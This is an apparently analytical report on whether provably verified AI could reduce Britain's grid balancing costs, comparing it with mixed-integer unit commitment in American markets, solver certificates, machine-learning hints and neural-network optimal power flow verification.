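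The limit on a route is partly a judgement about risk. NESO keeps flows low enough for the remaining lines to cope if one fails. For example, two identical lines that can each carry 1,000 MW could together carry 2,000 MW, but if one failed, the other would have to carry twice its limit. So NESO would allow only 1,000 MW across the pair and leave half the capacity unused in case of a fault.

Automatic control can release some of this capacity. Suppose a 400 MW wind farm north of the bottleneck agrees to let a relay disconnect it the moment either line fails. NESO can then let 1,400 MW flow, because the flow will drop to 1,000 MW as soon as a line fails. NESO buys this service, called an intertrip, on two of its busiest routes. Together with contracts for voltage and stability, the service saved £128m in 2025/26.

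A verified controller could extend the idea. After a fault, it might charge batteries north of the bottleneck, discharge others to the south and disconnect as little wind as possible, choosing a different combination each time. NESO could rely on the controller only with very strong evidence that it would act correctly within seconds of any fault it was meant to cover, since a mistake could overload the surviving line and start a blackout. A proof seems most likely to save money here, out of all the uses in this section. Cutting thermal costs by 10% would save £200m a year, several times what a 10% cut in reserve and response costs would save.

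That would be the headline saving, but the conventional baseline would include more intertrips, whose fixed rules engineers can check without AI, and better measurement of what the lines can carry. Cold wind cools a line and raises the current it can take, so a rating that follows the weather can release capacity on some of the windy days when NESO needs it most. ENA's *EIP 157* (2026) describes such dynamic ratings as a design option for overhead lines on Britain's transmission networks. However, other equipment on the same route can limit how much power it can carry, and the software that manages ratings was not built to handle several ratings that change within the day. Sensors and ordinary software could fix much of this.

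Maintenance planning is another example. In April 2026 NESO found that three planned line outages in the south-east would each require an extra gas plant for voltage support. NESO scheduled all three together, so it needed the plant once instead of three times and saved an estimated £7.1m. It puts its total savings from better outage planning at £54m in April and £329m in March. The March figure is questionable, because it implies that balancing would have cost about £700m that month instead of £373m. Scheduling outages naturally suits mixed-integer programming, and a neural network with a safety proof has no obvious advantage at it.

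Changes in market rules may also help. LCP Delta's *Reformed National Pricing Measures on GB Grid Constraint Costs* (2026) models savings from the government's planned pricing reforms and suggests that better use of cables to other countries could add to them. It also warns that projections of constraint costs are very sensitive to assumptions, and the same caution applies to any claim about what verified AI could save.

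### What ordinary dispatch software has achieved

Until late 2023 NESO's control room struggled to use batteries, because they are small and numerous and each instruction takes time. On 12 December 2023 NESO switched on the first stage of its Open Balancing Platform, software that can send instructions to many small units at once. By March 2026 the volume of battery actions in the Balancing Mechanism was more than fifteen times its April 2023 level. Part of this growth is due to new batteries. Modo Energy, a data firm, estimates that batteries saved consumers over £47m in the Balancing Mechanism between December 2024 and April 2026.

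NESO's *Electricity Markets Roadmap* (2026) estimates that dispatch software, outage planning and automation that reduces the need to turn down generation saved £1.22bn over 2023 to 2025. The average cost of a thermal constraint action fell from £167 per MWh in 2023 to £127 in 2025. NESO attributes this drop to its own efficiency, though cheaper gas probably helped.

Battery owners have long complained that NESO passes over their cheaper offers. NESO measures this with a skip rate, the share of the energy it should have bought in order of price but did not. The rate averaged 40% in the first three months of 2025. It fell to 32% by December and 30% in March 2026, then rose to 39% in July, when NESO skipped 241 of 615 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

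Some of these skips are sensible, so the skip rate overstates the inefficiency that a better controller could remove. Suppose NESO needs 1 MWh at 4 pm and another at 6 pm. A battery holds 1 MWh and offers it at £90, and the alternative is gas at £100 at 4 pm and £200 at 6 pm. Using the battery at 4 pm brings the total cost to £290, while saving it for 6 pm brings the total to £190. The cheaper plan counts as a skip because NESO passes over a £90 offer for a £100 one at 4 pm. Even a perfect optimizer would therefore have a skip rate above zero, and NESO would learn more from the optimality gap of its plan for the whole day.

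NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) suggests that early commitments to slower plants caused part of the summer's increase in skips. Prices were often low or negative, and the control room sometimes committed these plants early while keeping batteries free for later. When conditions changed, it no longer needed the batteries. Perfect foresight would have avoided some of these skips, but a safety proof would not provide that foresight.

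The amounts at stake appear moderate. NESO skipped about 2,565 GWh in 2025/26. If we guess that each skipped MWh would have been £20 cheaper than the one NESO bought instead, the skips cost £51m that year. Some of the same purchases are also counted in the £60m estimated above.

NESO is pursuing this money by conventional means. It has introduced new data fields that give the control room more information about what each battery can do, and it has developed a way to measure skips behind thermal constraints. As of August 2026, it planned to start reporting those skips later that year. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that further reforms may require smaller batteries to take part in the Balancing Mechanism and may change trading deadlines. A verified controller would need the same battery data for its world model, so the work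 on data is needed either way.

### Machine learning in the control room

NESO is adopting machine learning without waiting for proofs, starting with forecasts, and is rebuilding its models of national demand. From April to July 2026, its day-ahead forecast was off by an average of 805 MW, compared with a five-year average of 608 MW for the same months. Solar power is the main difficulty, because panels on homes and businesses reduce the demand that NESO sees and their output changes with cloud cover. Better forecasts would let NESO hold less reserve, which is the saving Dalrymple has in mind.

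In May 2026 NESO expected to have the new models in use by the end of June. By August it had moved the date to the third quarter, mainly because a transfer of its computer systems had caused long-running technical problems. For this use of AI, at least, the delay had nothing to do with guarantees. NESO can judge a demand forecast by its past accuracy, because the forecast doesn't control anything, and reserve capacity and control room staff can compensate for its errors.

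Other projects also do not hand over control. NESO's *Causal Analysis of Balancing Costs* used statistical methods to work out how much wind, demand, prices and line outages each affect the cost. Another project, on smoothing flows across constrained boundaries, had reached the feasibility report stage by June 2026.

The case for a guarantee is stronger when software controls devices directly, as in SAGEflex, the Oxford project on small devices at the edge of the grid. The government's plan for clean power by 2030 needs 10 to 12 GW of flexible demand from devices such as car chargers and heat pumps, which can shift their use to a better time. NESO's markets now have about 590 MW. If a faulty controller started a million 7 kW car chargers at once, demand would jump by 7 GW, far more than the output of any British power station. Testing the chargers separately would not reveal this danger,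 because each one would be working normally. A proof that covers the whole fleet could rule it out.

SAGEflex has not yet shown what such a proof would save, since its published test compared its method only with other forms of machine learning. A cheaper safeguard might also be enough, such as a random delay of a few minutes in each charger, which would spread out the jump whatever the controller did. NESO lists more mundane obstacles to flexible demand, including metering rules for small devices, which it has been relaxing, and the minimum size for taking part in one of its services, which it plans to lower.

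### The Iberian blackout

Dalrymple opened his argument with the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut off Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. By his account, it cost billions of euros and killed at least eight people. He wrote before the inquiries had finished, when experts suspected fluctuations in renewable output and problems with synchronization. He suggested that AI could prevent such events by making better use of storage and by keeping renewable plants from disturbing the grid's frequency.

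The Spanish government's inquiry, published in June 2025, and a factual report by European grid experts that October attribute the collapse to a chain reaction in which high voltage caused generators to disconnect. The disconnections raised the voltage further, causing more generators to disconnect. The last stage took less than a minute.

A proof about the controller that schedules power stations might have prevented one of the causes of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled few plants that could control voltage that day, and it did not replace one that dropped out the evening before. If the specification had required voltage to stay within limits after any likely disturbance, the controller would have had to schedule another plant or report that it could find no safe plan. However, an ordinary mixed-integer schedule can also require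 a minimum number of voltage-controlling plants in each region, and the hard part was knowing how many the grid needed.

The control room's actions would have been harder to prove safe. In the half-hour before the collapse, power was swinging back and forth across the European grid. Operators reconnected lines and reduced exports to France to calm the swings, but these steps raised the voltage in Spain. To detect this conflict, a verified controller would have needed a world model that included both the swings and the voltage, in much more detail than software for scheduling power stations normally uses.

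Other causes of the blackout would have violated the proof's assumptions. Some power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and some generators disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which they were allowed to. A proof that assumed they complied would have remained valid despite the blackout. The monitoring in Dalrymple's scheme might have revealed in the preceding weeks that some plants were underperforming, but during the collapse it would have left only seconds to act. Stricter testing of power stations would address the problem more directly, as would making wind and solar farms help control voltage, which Spain's rules did not then require of most of them.

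Voltage support, the service Spain was short of, cost NESO £40.8m in July 2026 alone, so anyone trying to cut Britain's balancing costs will be tempted to buy less of it. Spain's experience suggests that a proof might be most valuable here for checking how far voltage support can safely be cut. If a national blackout would cost £5bn, a proof that cut the yearly chance of one by one percentage point would be worth £50m a year, nearly as much as the 10% saving on reserve and response. If it cut the chance by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth £5m a year.

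## Mixed-integer programming in American electricity markets

In August 2004 PJM, which runs the grid and wholesale electricity market for a large part of the eastern United States, switched to software that uses mixed-integer programming (MIP) to decide which power stations run each day. Other American operators followed. Estimates of the savings range from tens of millions to billions of dollars a year. The software proved how close each plan was to the cheapest possible one, without using a neural network.

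Large power stations can take hours to start, so the operator has to choose in advance which ones will run. Engineers call this decision unit commitment. According to Iowa State University's *Unit Commitment*, the problem commonly covers the next 24 or 48 hours and forms the basis of current day-ahead markets.

### Three plants and one hour

Suppose an operator needs 500 MW for one hour tomorrow and has three plants. Each plant has a fixed cost for any hour it runs, plus a cost for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it produces.

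| Plant | Fixed cost per hour | Cost per MWh | Minimum output | Maximum output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | $20 | 200 MW | 400 MW |
| B | $4,500 | $25 | 100 MW | 300 MW |
| C | $600 | $48 | 50 MW | 150 MW |

A MIP solver first *relaxes* the problem by allowing the operator to run a fraction of a plant for the same fraction of its fixed cost. Power then costs $30 per MWh from A, $40 from B and $52 from C. The cheapest relaxed plan takes 400 MW from A and 100 MW from a third of B, for $16,000. The operator can't actually run a third of B, but the relaxation allows every real plan as well as many impossible ones, so no real plan can cost less than $16,000.

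Running all of B instead gives a feasible plan that costs $19,000. The optimality gap is the $3,000 difference divided by the $16,000 lower bound, or about 19%.

The solver narrows the gap by *branching* on B, the plant that was only partly on in the earlier relaxed plan. If B is off, the cheapest relaxed plan uses all of A and two-thirds of C and costs $17,200. If B is on, the operator pays all of its fixed cost, and the cheapest relaxed plan uses all of B and half of A and costs $18,000. Every real plan falls into one of these two cases, so none can cost less than $17,200.

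With B off, running the whole of C gives a real plan that costs $17,400. The solver can now discard every plan that uses B, because none costs less than $18,000. This step is the *bound* in "branch and bound". The gap has fallen to 1.2%, so an operator who accepts a 2% gap could stop here. Branching on C closes the gap. With B and C both off, A cannot meet demand, and with C on, the relaxed plan is the same $17,400 plan.

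With three plants, a person could check all eight on/off combinations. But *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems* (Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed, 2019) schedules up to 1,388 generators over 24 hours, which takes 33,312 on/off choices. Real problems also include start-up costs, minimum running times, reserves and limits on how fast each plant can change its output. Bounding makes these problems manageable because it can rule out an enormous number of plans at once.

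### Surviving the loss of a line

Suppose that two lines connect plant A to its customers and each can carry 300 MW. In America, as in Britain, the plan must still work if any one line fails, so the operator adds a constraint that limits A to 300 MW, down from 400 MW in the $17,400 plan. A and C can then supply only 450 MW between them, so the cheapest plan now uses A with B instead of C. It costs $19,500, which means the security constraint adds $2,100 for that hour.

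In a real network, power spreads over many paths. The constraint for one line after the failure of another has the form

−F ≤ Σ δ_b × (production at b − demand at b) ≤ F

where F is the line's limit after the failure, the sum runs over all points b in the network, and δ_b is the share of an extra megawatt at b that would flow along the line. A grid with 10,000 lines can need hundreds of millions of these constraints. The solver therefore leaves most of them out at first. A separate program tests the plan against each failure, adds the constraints that the plan violates and sends the problem back. At PJM, this took two or three rounds.

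The proof covers only the cost and constraints in the model. Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson explain in *On Mixed Integer Programming Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem* (2018) that operators usually approximate the physics of alternating current with linear equations and include only a small subset of the network's limits. Operators run more accurate checks after the solver has finished. Slides published by FERC (2020), the federal energy regulator, list among current practices a "deterministic" model, which plans for a single forecast. The usual linear approximation also leaves out voltage, and voltage problems brought down the Spanish grid in 2025. A plan can therefore be provably within 0.1% of the cheapest and still fail because demand is higher than forecast or two lines fail together.

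### Why the operators switched

Before MIP, most American operators used Lagrangian relaxation (LR). Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren describe it as the only practical method at the time for a problem of that size. An LR program sets a trial price for electricity, works out which plants would make a profit at that price and adjusts the price until supply roughly meets demand.

In the three-plant example without the line limits, this fails because no price gives 500 MW. Below $40 per MWh, only A would make a profit, and it supplies 400 MW. Above $40, B also runs at full output, and the total rises to 700 MW. The cheapest plan is to run A and C without B, but no price selects it because C makes no profit until the price passes $52. Real LR programs need extra rules to repair such schedules, and the repaired schedule may not be the best one.

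MIP had long been too slow, and a 1989 industry report called it "theoretically complicated and computationally cumbersome" (quoted in Eldridge and O'Neill, 2018, *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment*). Solvers then improved. *Modeling and Computational Enhancements for Efficient Transformation* (O'Neill, 2010) gives solution times for a one-day test problem run on the same hardware with different versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver. The 1993 version had not finished after 1,646 seconds, while the 1999 version took 4.2 seconds and the 2007 version took 1.1 seconds.

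PJM also had a growing problem to solve, as the number of plants it scheduled rose from about 500 to over 1,100 in a few years. Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott, who worked for the software's supplier and for PJM, describe the change. Under LR, even a simple new rule, such as a limit on how fast a plant can raise its output, could require a research project. Under MIP, an engineer could write it down as another constraint. PJM's version of LR also could not calculate how far its plan was from the optimum, so the proof was new to PJM as well as the better plans. O'Neill dates MISO's switch to 2008 and California's to 2009. (MISO is the operator for much of the Midwest.)

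Streiffert and colleagues compared the two methods on two of PJM's problems. In a day-ahead case with 885 plants, the costs differed by only $5,682, or 0.003%. In a seven-day reliability study with 593 plants, LR got stuck on a plan that cost $119.0m, while MIP found one for $99.9m and proved that it was within 0.34% of the optimum. They add that the two methods' costs were usually much closer in reliability studies, and that a better version of LR might have avoided the problem. The yearly saving therefore depends heavily on how often LR got stuck. Three failures as large as the one in the reliability study would cost about $57m, while a difference of $5,682 every day would add up to only about $2m a year.

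### What the savings figures measure

The best-known figure comes from MISO, which won the 2011 Franz Edelman Award, a prize for applied optimization from the professional body INFORMS. The table lists MISO's figure with the others.

| Estimated saving | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| $56m at PJM | PJM press release, June 2004 | A forecast, made two months before the switch |
| $90m a year at PJM | Ott (2010), cited by Eldridge and O’Neill | Production costs under LR and MIP |
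| $250m a year at PJM, over $25m in California | O’Neill | The earlier method and MIP, with no calculation shown |
| $5bn a year in the United States | Knueven and colleagues, citing a 2017 work by O'Neill | LR and MIP at all operators that switched |
| $2.1bn to $3.0bn at MISO, 2007 to 2010 | INFORMS | The region with and without MISO's services |

MISO's annual *Value Proposition* study estimates what the region gains from having MISO at all, so the billions in benefits it reports do not measure the value of mixed-integer programming. INFORMS's *MISO Applies Operations Research to Energy and Ancillary Services Markets* contrasts the new markets with the earlier industry, in which each utility had a "localized focus". If one utility runs an expensive plant while its neighbour's cheaper one stands idle, a shared market saves money with almost any competent scheduling method.

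The 2011 edition of the study put that year's total benefits at $2.2bn to $2.7bn, according to Windpower Engineering's *MISO delivers billions in benefits to region*. Better commitment and dispatch contributed $426m to $470m, or less than a fifth. The rest came from items such as reliability, wind integration and help with compliance. Even the amount for commitment and dispatch includes the effect of pooling the region's plants as well as that of the software. O'Neill's table, which is meant to isolate the effect of MIP, has no estimate for MISO.

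The three PJM figures all concern the switch to MIP, but the largest is more than four times the smallest. O'Neill was FERC's chief economic adviser, but he gave his figures as personal views, not the Commission's. The $5bn would be about 1.25% of the American electricity market, which Xavier and colleagues put at $400bn a year. That is possible if LR often failed badly, but it would be hard to reach if most days looked like PJM's day-ahead case. The $90m is probably the safest figure to rely on, because it covers one operator and one kind of cost, and it is still a large return on a change of software.

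Most of the saving came from finding cheaper plans, which save the same amount with or without a proof of how close they are to the optimum. The proof helps the operator decide when to stop searching and answer a plant's owner who asks why the plant was left out. Streiffert and colleagues write that a plan even 1% from the optimum would be too hard to defend to owners. PJM accepted optimality gaps of 0.1% for the day-ahead market and 0.5% for reliability studies.

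A plant owner can still have a complaint when the gap is small. If B's fixed cost were $2,900 instead of $4,500, running A with B would cost $17,400, the same as running A with C. The solver could return either plan with a gap of zero, and the owner of B or C would lose the business because of arbitrary details of the search. Sioshansi and colleagues point out that schedules with similar total costs can leave individual plants with very different profits.

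### How much is left to save

The gap limits what any other method can save in the same model, so a neural network, verified or not, could improve on a plan with a 0.1% gap by at most 0.1%. If we treat the whole $400bn market as cost, the most it could save is about $400m a year across the country. The real figure is probably lower, because plans are often better than the solver has proved. In the three-plant example, the operator who stopped at a gap of 1.2% already had the cheapest plan.

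Larger savings would have to come from changing the model. O'Neill's main example is switching lines off on purpose. Electricity divides among all available paths, so a weak line can limit how much power the strong lines around it carry. In his example with three connected points, switching off one line lets the cheapest generator produce more and cuts the cost from $20,000 to $15,000. On a model of New England's network, switching saved 15%, or about $0.5bn a year. On two standard test networks, it saved up to 16% even when the network had to be able to survive a failure.

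These were proofs of concept on a simplified network, and O'Neill says the problem took too long to solve to optimality. Machine learning could therefore help by solving it faster. Operators would also want good evidence before disconnecting a healthy line, so a safety proof might be more useful here than in ordinary scheduling. But a MIP can also include the security rule for switched lines, and O'Neill argues that even a suboptimal plan is acceptable if it beats the current one.

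### Checking the solver's proof

A reported gap of 0.1% is only as reliable as the solver that computed it, and modern solvers contain several hundred thousand lines of code. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) calls it unrealistic to prove that so much code is correct and recommends a certificate for each solved problem instead. Dalrymple's scheme for verified AI takes the same approach.

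Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, designed a format for such certificates. Each line must follow from earlier ones by one of a few simple rules. The checker may add up constraints after multiplying them by suitable numbers, round a bound on a whole number, or split the problem into cases and join the results. For the three plants without the line limits, the certificate would run roughly as follows:

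1. Assume that B is off. A supplies at most 400 MW, so C must supply at least 100 MW, which is two-thirds of its maximum.
2. C is either on or off, so round two-thirds up to one. C is on.
3. Power from A costs at least $30 per MWh, so the total is at least 400 × $30 + $600 + 100 × $48 = $17,400.
4. Assume instead that B is on. The total is at least $4,500 + 300 × $25 + 200 × $30 = $18,000.
5. B is either off or on, so every plan costs at least $17,400.

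A checker can verify these steps without information about how the solver found them or why it branched on B. Anyone can also write a second checker to guard against mistakes in the first, and *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) does this with general-purpose logic solvers.

Cheung and colleagues tested the format on 107 problems. On the 39 easier ones that their solver completed both with and without certificates, average solving time rose from 23 to 48 seconds with certificates, partly because they ruled out some of the solver's faster methods. Checking the certificates took about 12 seconds. Within limits of one hour and 10 gigabytes of output, the solver completed 54 of the 57 easier problems without certificates but only 39 with them. That would have been a serious handicap for a grid operator, since operators would like a schedule within 10 to 15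 minutes, according to Knueven and colleagues.

In an electricity market, the certificate mainly protects customers from overpaying. A simple program can already check that a plan meets demand and obeys the model's limits by putting the numbers into the constraints. The claim that no cheaper plan exists is much harder to check. If a bug makes that claim false, the plan costs more than it should but is no less safe.

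### Adding machine learning to the solver

Operators solve nearly the same problem every day, so past solutions can help solve new ones. For each of nine large test systems based on European grids, Xavier and colleagues generated 300 variations with different costs and demand, and used the solutions to train simple prediction methods. They then timed the solver on 50 new variations of each system.

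| Hint given to the solver | Average time | Speed-up | Proof for the full problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 227 s | 1.0 | Yes |
| Line limits likely to matter | 80 s | 2.8 | Yes |
| Line limits and a partial starting plan | 53 s | 4.3 | Yes |
| Line limits and on/off choices fixed in advance | 22 s | 10.2 | No |

The first two kinds of hint affect only where the solver starts. If the prediction misses a line limit, the solver finds the violation and adds the limit. If the starting plan is poor, the solver replaces it. A bad hint slows the solver but can't invalidate the proof. *Exploiting Instance and Variable Similarity to Improve Learning-Enhanced Branching* (2022) develops learned rules for choosing which plant to branch on next in unit commitment. A bad rule also slows the solver, but the proof remains valid because branching is valid in any order.

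Fixing choices in advance is riskier because the solver's proof then covers only the smaller problem that remains. On average, fixing removed 94% of the on/off choices. Suppose a predictor learns that plant B runs on most days and fixes it as on. In the three-plant example, the solver would return the $19,000 plan with a gap of zero, without checking the $17,400 plan.

In the tests, the recommended method made no such mistake, and its worst plan was within 0.08% of the optimum. This required careful filtering of the predictions, because when Xavier and colleagues used them without first testing their accuracy, 76% of the problems had no valid plan left. When the researchers raised average costs and demand above the levels in the training data, the speed-ups fell to 3.6 times with the proof and 8.6 times without it, and on one of the nine systems the worst gap reached 0.13%, just over the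 0.1% target. All the variations were artificial and kept the same plants and lines, so a closed power station or a new cable would have been a harder test.

In the experiment, the proof added about 30 seconds, increasing the total from 22 to 53. An operator with ten minutes can easily wait that long. It could also use the quick plan immediately and give it to the full solver as a starting point, then get the proof a little later. The delay would matter more in a market that had to reschedule every few seconds. Operators have been interested in hints of this kind for some time, and MISO (2020) lists "constraint and variable hints to MIP solver" in its research plan.

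### AI-written models and heuristics

Language models can now turn a written description of a scheduling problem into MIP code, and coding agents can run the code, time it and try again. This suits unit commitment well, because engineers can formulate the same plants and rules in many ways, and some formulations are much faster to solve than others. Knueven and colleagues compared 41 formulations on 68 problems and created one that beat all the earlier ones. They note that it is difficult to predict which formulation will be fastest. Somebody therefore has to test them, and an AI agent can do much of that work.

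An operator doesn't have to trust an AI that suggests a starting plan or a branching rule, because the solver still calculates its own bound and a certificate can confirm that bound. Better AI therefore improves conventional scheduling even if nothing has been proved about the AI, and this raises the baseline that a verified controller has to beat. FERC, which regulates market operators, also encourages such improvements. Its *Increasing Efficiency through Improved Software* promotes new modelling software for electricity markets and lists a technical conference on 7–8 July 2026.

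An AI that writes the model itself needs more supervision. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) explains that a certificate establishes a result only for the integer program written in its file. That project used a separate checker, written in the proof assistant Coq, to confirm that the file described the right problem. A mathematical conjecture has an exact statement to compare the file with, but engineers have to compare a power grid model with equipment data, market rules and their own knowledge of the network. If an AI left out the limit on plant A's two lines, the solver would return the $17,400 plan with a valid certificate, and the failure of either line would overload the other.

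## Neural networks that replace a power-flow solver

After a grid operator decides which power stations to run, it must decide how much each one produces. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand, obey the physics of the grid, and stay within the limits of its equipment. Operators solve it with numerical software. A trained neural network can produce an answer thousands of times faster, but an ordinary network doesn't guarantee that the answer stays within those limits. Since 2020, researchers have been proving how badly such networks can violate them.

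### Two versions of the problem

A bus is a point where lines, plants or customers connect. The full version of the problem, AC optimal power flow, covers the voltage at every bus and the active and reactive power of every generator. The flow between buses i and k depends on terms such as vᵢvₖ sin θᵢₖ, where vᵢ and vₖ are the two voltages and θᵢₖ is the difference in their timing. These products and sines make the problem hard because a solver can find a plan that beats all similar plans without showing whether a very different one would be cheaper.

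Operators usually schedule with the simplified version, a linear approximation that engineers call DC even though it describes an alternating-current grid. It holds every voltage at its normal level, ignores reactive power and replaces the sine of a small angle with the angle itself, so a solver can quickly find the global optimum of the simplified problem.

AC solvers are slower, and their speed varies. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AC solver took 24 seconds at normal demand on a synthetic 2,000-bus grid covering Texas, and 83 seconds when demand rose by less than 10%.

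### Why a network is fast and how it breaks limits

A power-flow solver starts from a guess, measures how far the equations are from balancing, improves the guess and repeats, sometimes hundreds of times. A neural network trained on solved cases instead computes its answer in one pass through a fixed list of multiplications and additions, and a graphics processor can run thousands of cases at once.

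Training pushes the network's answers close to the solver's on average. But the cheapest plan usually runs some line or plant at its limit, so even a small error in the wrong direction breaks that limit. Penalizing violations during training doesn't guarantee that the limits hold, as *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) notes. In the AC problem, the permitted settings can also form separate regions, as Bhan and colleagues explain, and the cheapest plan can jump from one region to another as demand rises. A network's output changes gradually, so it has to pass through settings that aren't permitted to get from one region to the other.

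A network's answers can cost nearly the same as a solver's and still violate the grid's physical constraints. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) tested a released version of GridSFM, a 15-million-parameter network from Microsoft and university researchers. After further training on 100 solved Texas cases, its answer in a typical case cost within 0.44% of the solver's. But its answers overloaded a line in 24% of cases, and in a typical case supply and demand at the worst bus differed by 89 MW. On a 500-bus South Carolina grid, every answer overloaded at least one line.

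### Proving the worst case with two units

Suppose a city's demand d varies between 60 and 100 MW. A hydro plant supplies power at £20 per MWh over a line that can carry 80 MW, and a local gas plant of up to 40 MW supplies the rest at £50. The cheapest plan uses as much hydro power as the line allows. Training has produced a network that sets the hydro plant's output to

p = d − 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂

where h₁ = max(0, d − 84) and h₂ = max(0, d − 92). Each h is the output of a ReLU unit, which passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise returns zero. Engineers who test the network at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 MW find a worst overload of 1 MW, at a demand of 90.

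To find the true worst case, they give each unit a binary variable that records whether it is on. For the first unit, d − 84 lies between −24 and 16, so they write

h₁ ≥ 0

h₁ ≥ d − 84

h₁ ≤ 16b₁

h₁ ≤ d − 84 + 24(1 − b₁)

If b₁ is 0, these constraints force h₁ to be 0 and limit demand to at most 84 MW. If b₁ is 1, they force h₁ to equal d − 84. The second unit has the same four constraints with its own numbers. A MIP solver can maximise the overload, p − 80, over every permitted demand.

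| b₁ | b₂ | Demand (MW) | Hydro output (MW) | Largest overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 to 84 | d | 4 MW |
| 1 | 0 | 84 to 92 | 126 − 0.5d | 4 MW |
| 1 | 1 | 92 to 100 | 80 | None |
| 0 | 1 | Impossible | | |

The overload therefore never exceeds 4 MW. It reaches 4 MW at a demand of 84, which the tests missed. A network with 150 units has 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, but branch and bound can rule out most of them in large groups.

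### The first proved bounds

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, were the first to compute such bounds for networks that solve the DC problem. For each grid, they solved 100,000 sample cases, letting each load vary separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and trained five networks on them. Each network had three layers of 50 units. The table gives averages over the five networks, in MW.

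| Grid | Maximum demand | Generator violation: worst sample | Generator violation: bound | Line overload: worst sample | Line overload: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 315 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 buses | 1,251 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 4,242 | 149 | 998 | 16 | 511 |
| 300 buses | 23,526 | 475 | 3,659 | 693 | 3,449 |

On the 57-bus grid, the networks never overload a line. The results on the other grids are more worrying. On the 118-bus grid, a generator setting could be almost 1,000 MW outside its limits, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum demand, although the largest violation in 100,000 samples was only 149 MW. About half of the worst generator violations occurred at the generator that makes up the difference between demand and the other generators' settings, where the network's errors add up.

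The computation took about five minutes on average on a laptop. Bounding the extra cost was harder, and the solver did not finish within three hours on the two largest grids. On the 118-bus grid, the worst-case extra cost was 1.6%, compared with 0.2% in the samples.

Venzke and colleagues took a shortcut that weakens these proofs. They fixed every unit that was always on or always off in the samples, which was more than half of the units. Strictly, the bounds therefore cover only inputs that leave those units unchanged. If the city's engineers had sampled only demand below 92 MW, the same shortcut would have fixed b₂ at 0 and removed all higher demand from the search.

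Venzke and colleagues also shrank the bounds by verifying the networks over a narrower range of demand than they were trained on, because the worst cases lay at the edges of the training range. Cutting 8 percentage points from each end of the range reduced every bound on three of the grids to less than a fifth of its original size.

### AC power flow and larger grids

*Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) notes that the MIP method scales poorly to large grids and more complex networks. Newer verifiers start without binary variables and enclose each unit between straight lines. In the city, 1.5h₁ is never less than 1.1(d − 84), and 0.5h₂ is never more than 0.1(d − 60). Therefore

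p ≤ d − 1.1(d − 84) + 0.1(d − 60) = 86.4

Demand cancels out, which proves without any search that the overload is at most 6.4 MW. The true maximum is 4 MW. If the verifier splits the range at 84 MW and draws new lines for each half, it gets a bound of exactly 4 MW.

Tools that combine such lines with splitting, and run on graphics processors, did best in the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers, whose benchmarks include an AC power-flow network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The winning tool returned one such result. The organisers would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that others can check, as some MIP solvers already do.

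In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used the straight-line method to bound violations of every operating limit on AC grids of 57 to 793 buses. They also added the bounds to the training penalty, so that training reduced the worst-case violations. On the 793-bus grid, this cut the largest possible voltage violation from 53 times the normal voltage to 0.35 times. On the 57-bus grid, it eliminated line overloads.

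A violation of 0.35 is still far too large for a real grid, as Giraud and colleagues more or less concede. The true worst case may be smaller, because the verifier ran out of time. It lies between 0.05, the worst violation in 5,000 test cases, and 0.35.

A deeper problem is that these bounds do not cover the state that the real grid will settle into when plants adopt the neural network's settings. The fully verified networks output the voltage at every bus, and a formula that a verifier can handle then gives the flows. But the voltages do not quite match the demand that the network was given as input. On the 793-bus grid, the average error at individual loads was about 15%, compared with 10% without the safety training. The proof therefore applies to a grid whose customers use somewhat different amounts of power.

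Giraud and colleagues also trained networks that output only generator settings. A conventional power-flow calculation then uses those settings and the demand to compute every voltage and flow, so supply matches demand exactly. However, the verifier cannot analyze the calculation's repeated steps, so it could bound violations only at the generators. Engineers therefore have to choose between a network they can fully verify and one whose answers satisfy the power-flow equations.

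### Running the solver, repairing the answer or certifying its cost

The simplest alternative is to keep the solver. On the Texas grid, the two faster AC solvers that Kemabonta and colleagues tried took 3.4 and 6.3 seconds per case on an ordinary processor. They solved 498 of 500 cases, with no overloaded lines in those solutions. The neural network took 1.3 seconds but still needed a solver to make its answers usable.

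An operator can also *repair* the network's answer. Suppose the network sets the city's hydro plant to 75 MW and its gas plant to 20 MW when demand is 100 MW. The plan is 5 MW short, which is a fifth of the plants' combined unused capacity of 25 MW. A simple repair raises each plant's output by a fifth of its own unused capacity, to 76 MW for hydro and 24 MW for gas. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) builds a similar repair step into networks for the DC problem.

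AC repairs take more work. Bhan and colleagues use a solver to find the permitted plan closest to the network's answer. On a 10,000-bus grid, the solver found a permitted plan in all 100 test cases, in about a sixth as many steps as it needed to solve the full problem. The repaired plans typically cost 0.57% more than the full problem's solutions. On a 6,470-bus grid, the extra cost was 2%.

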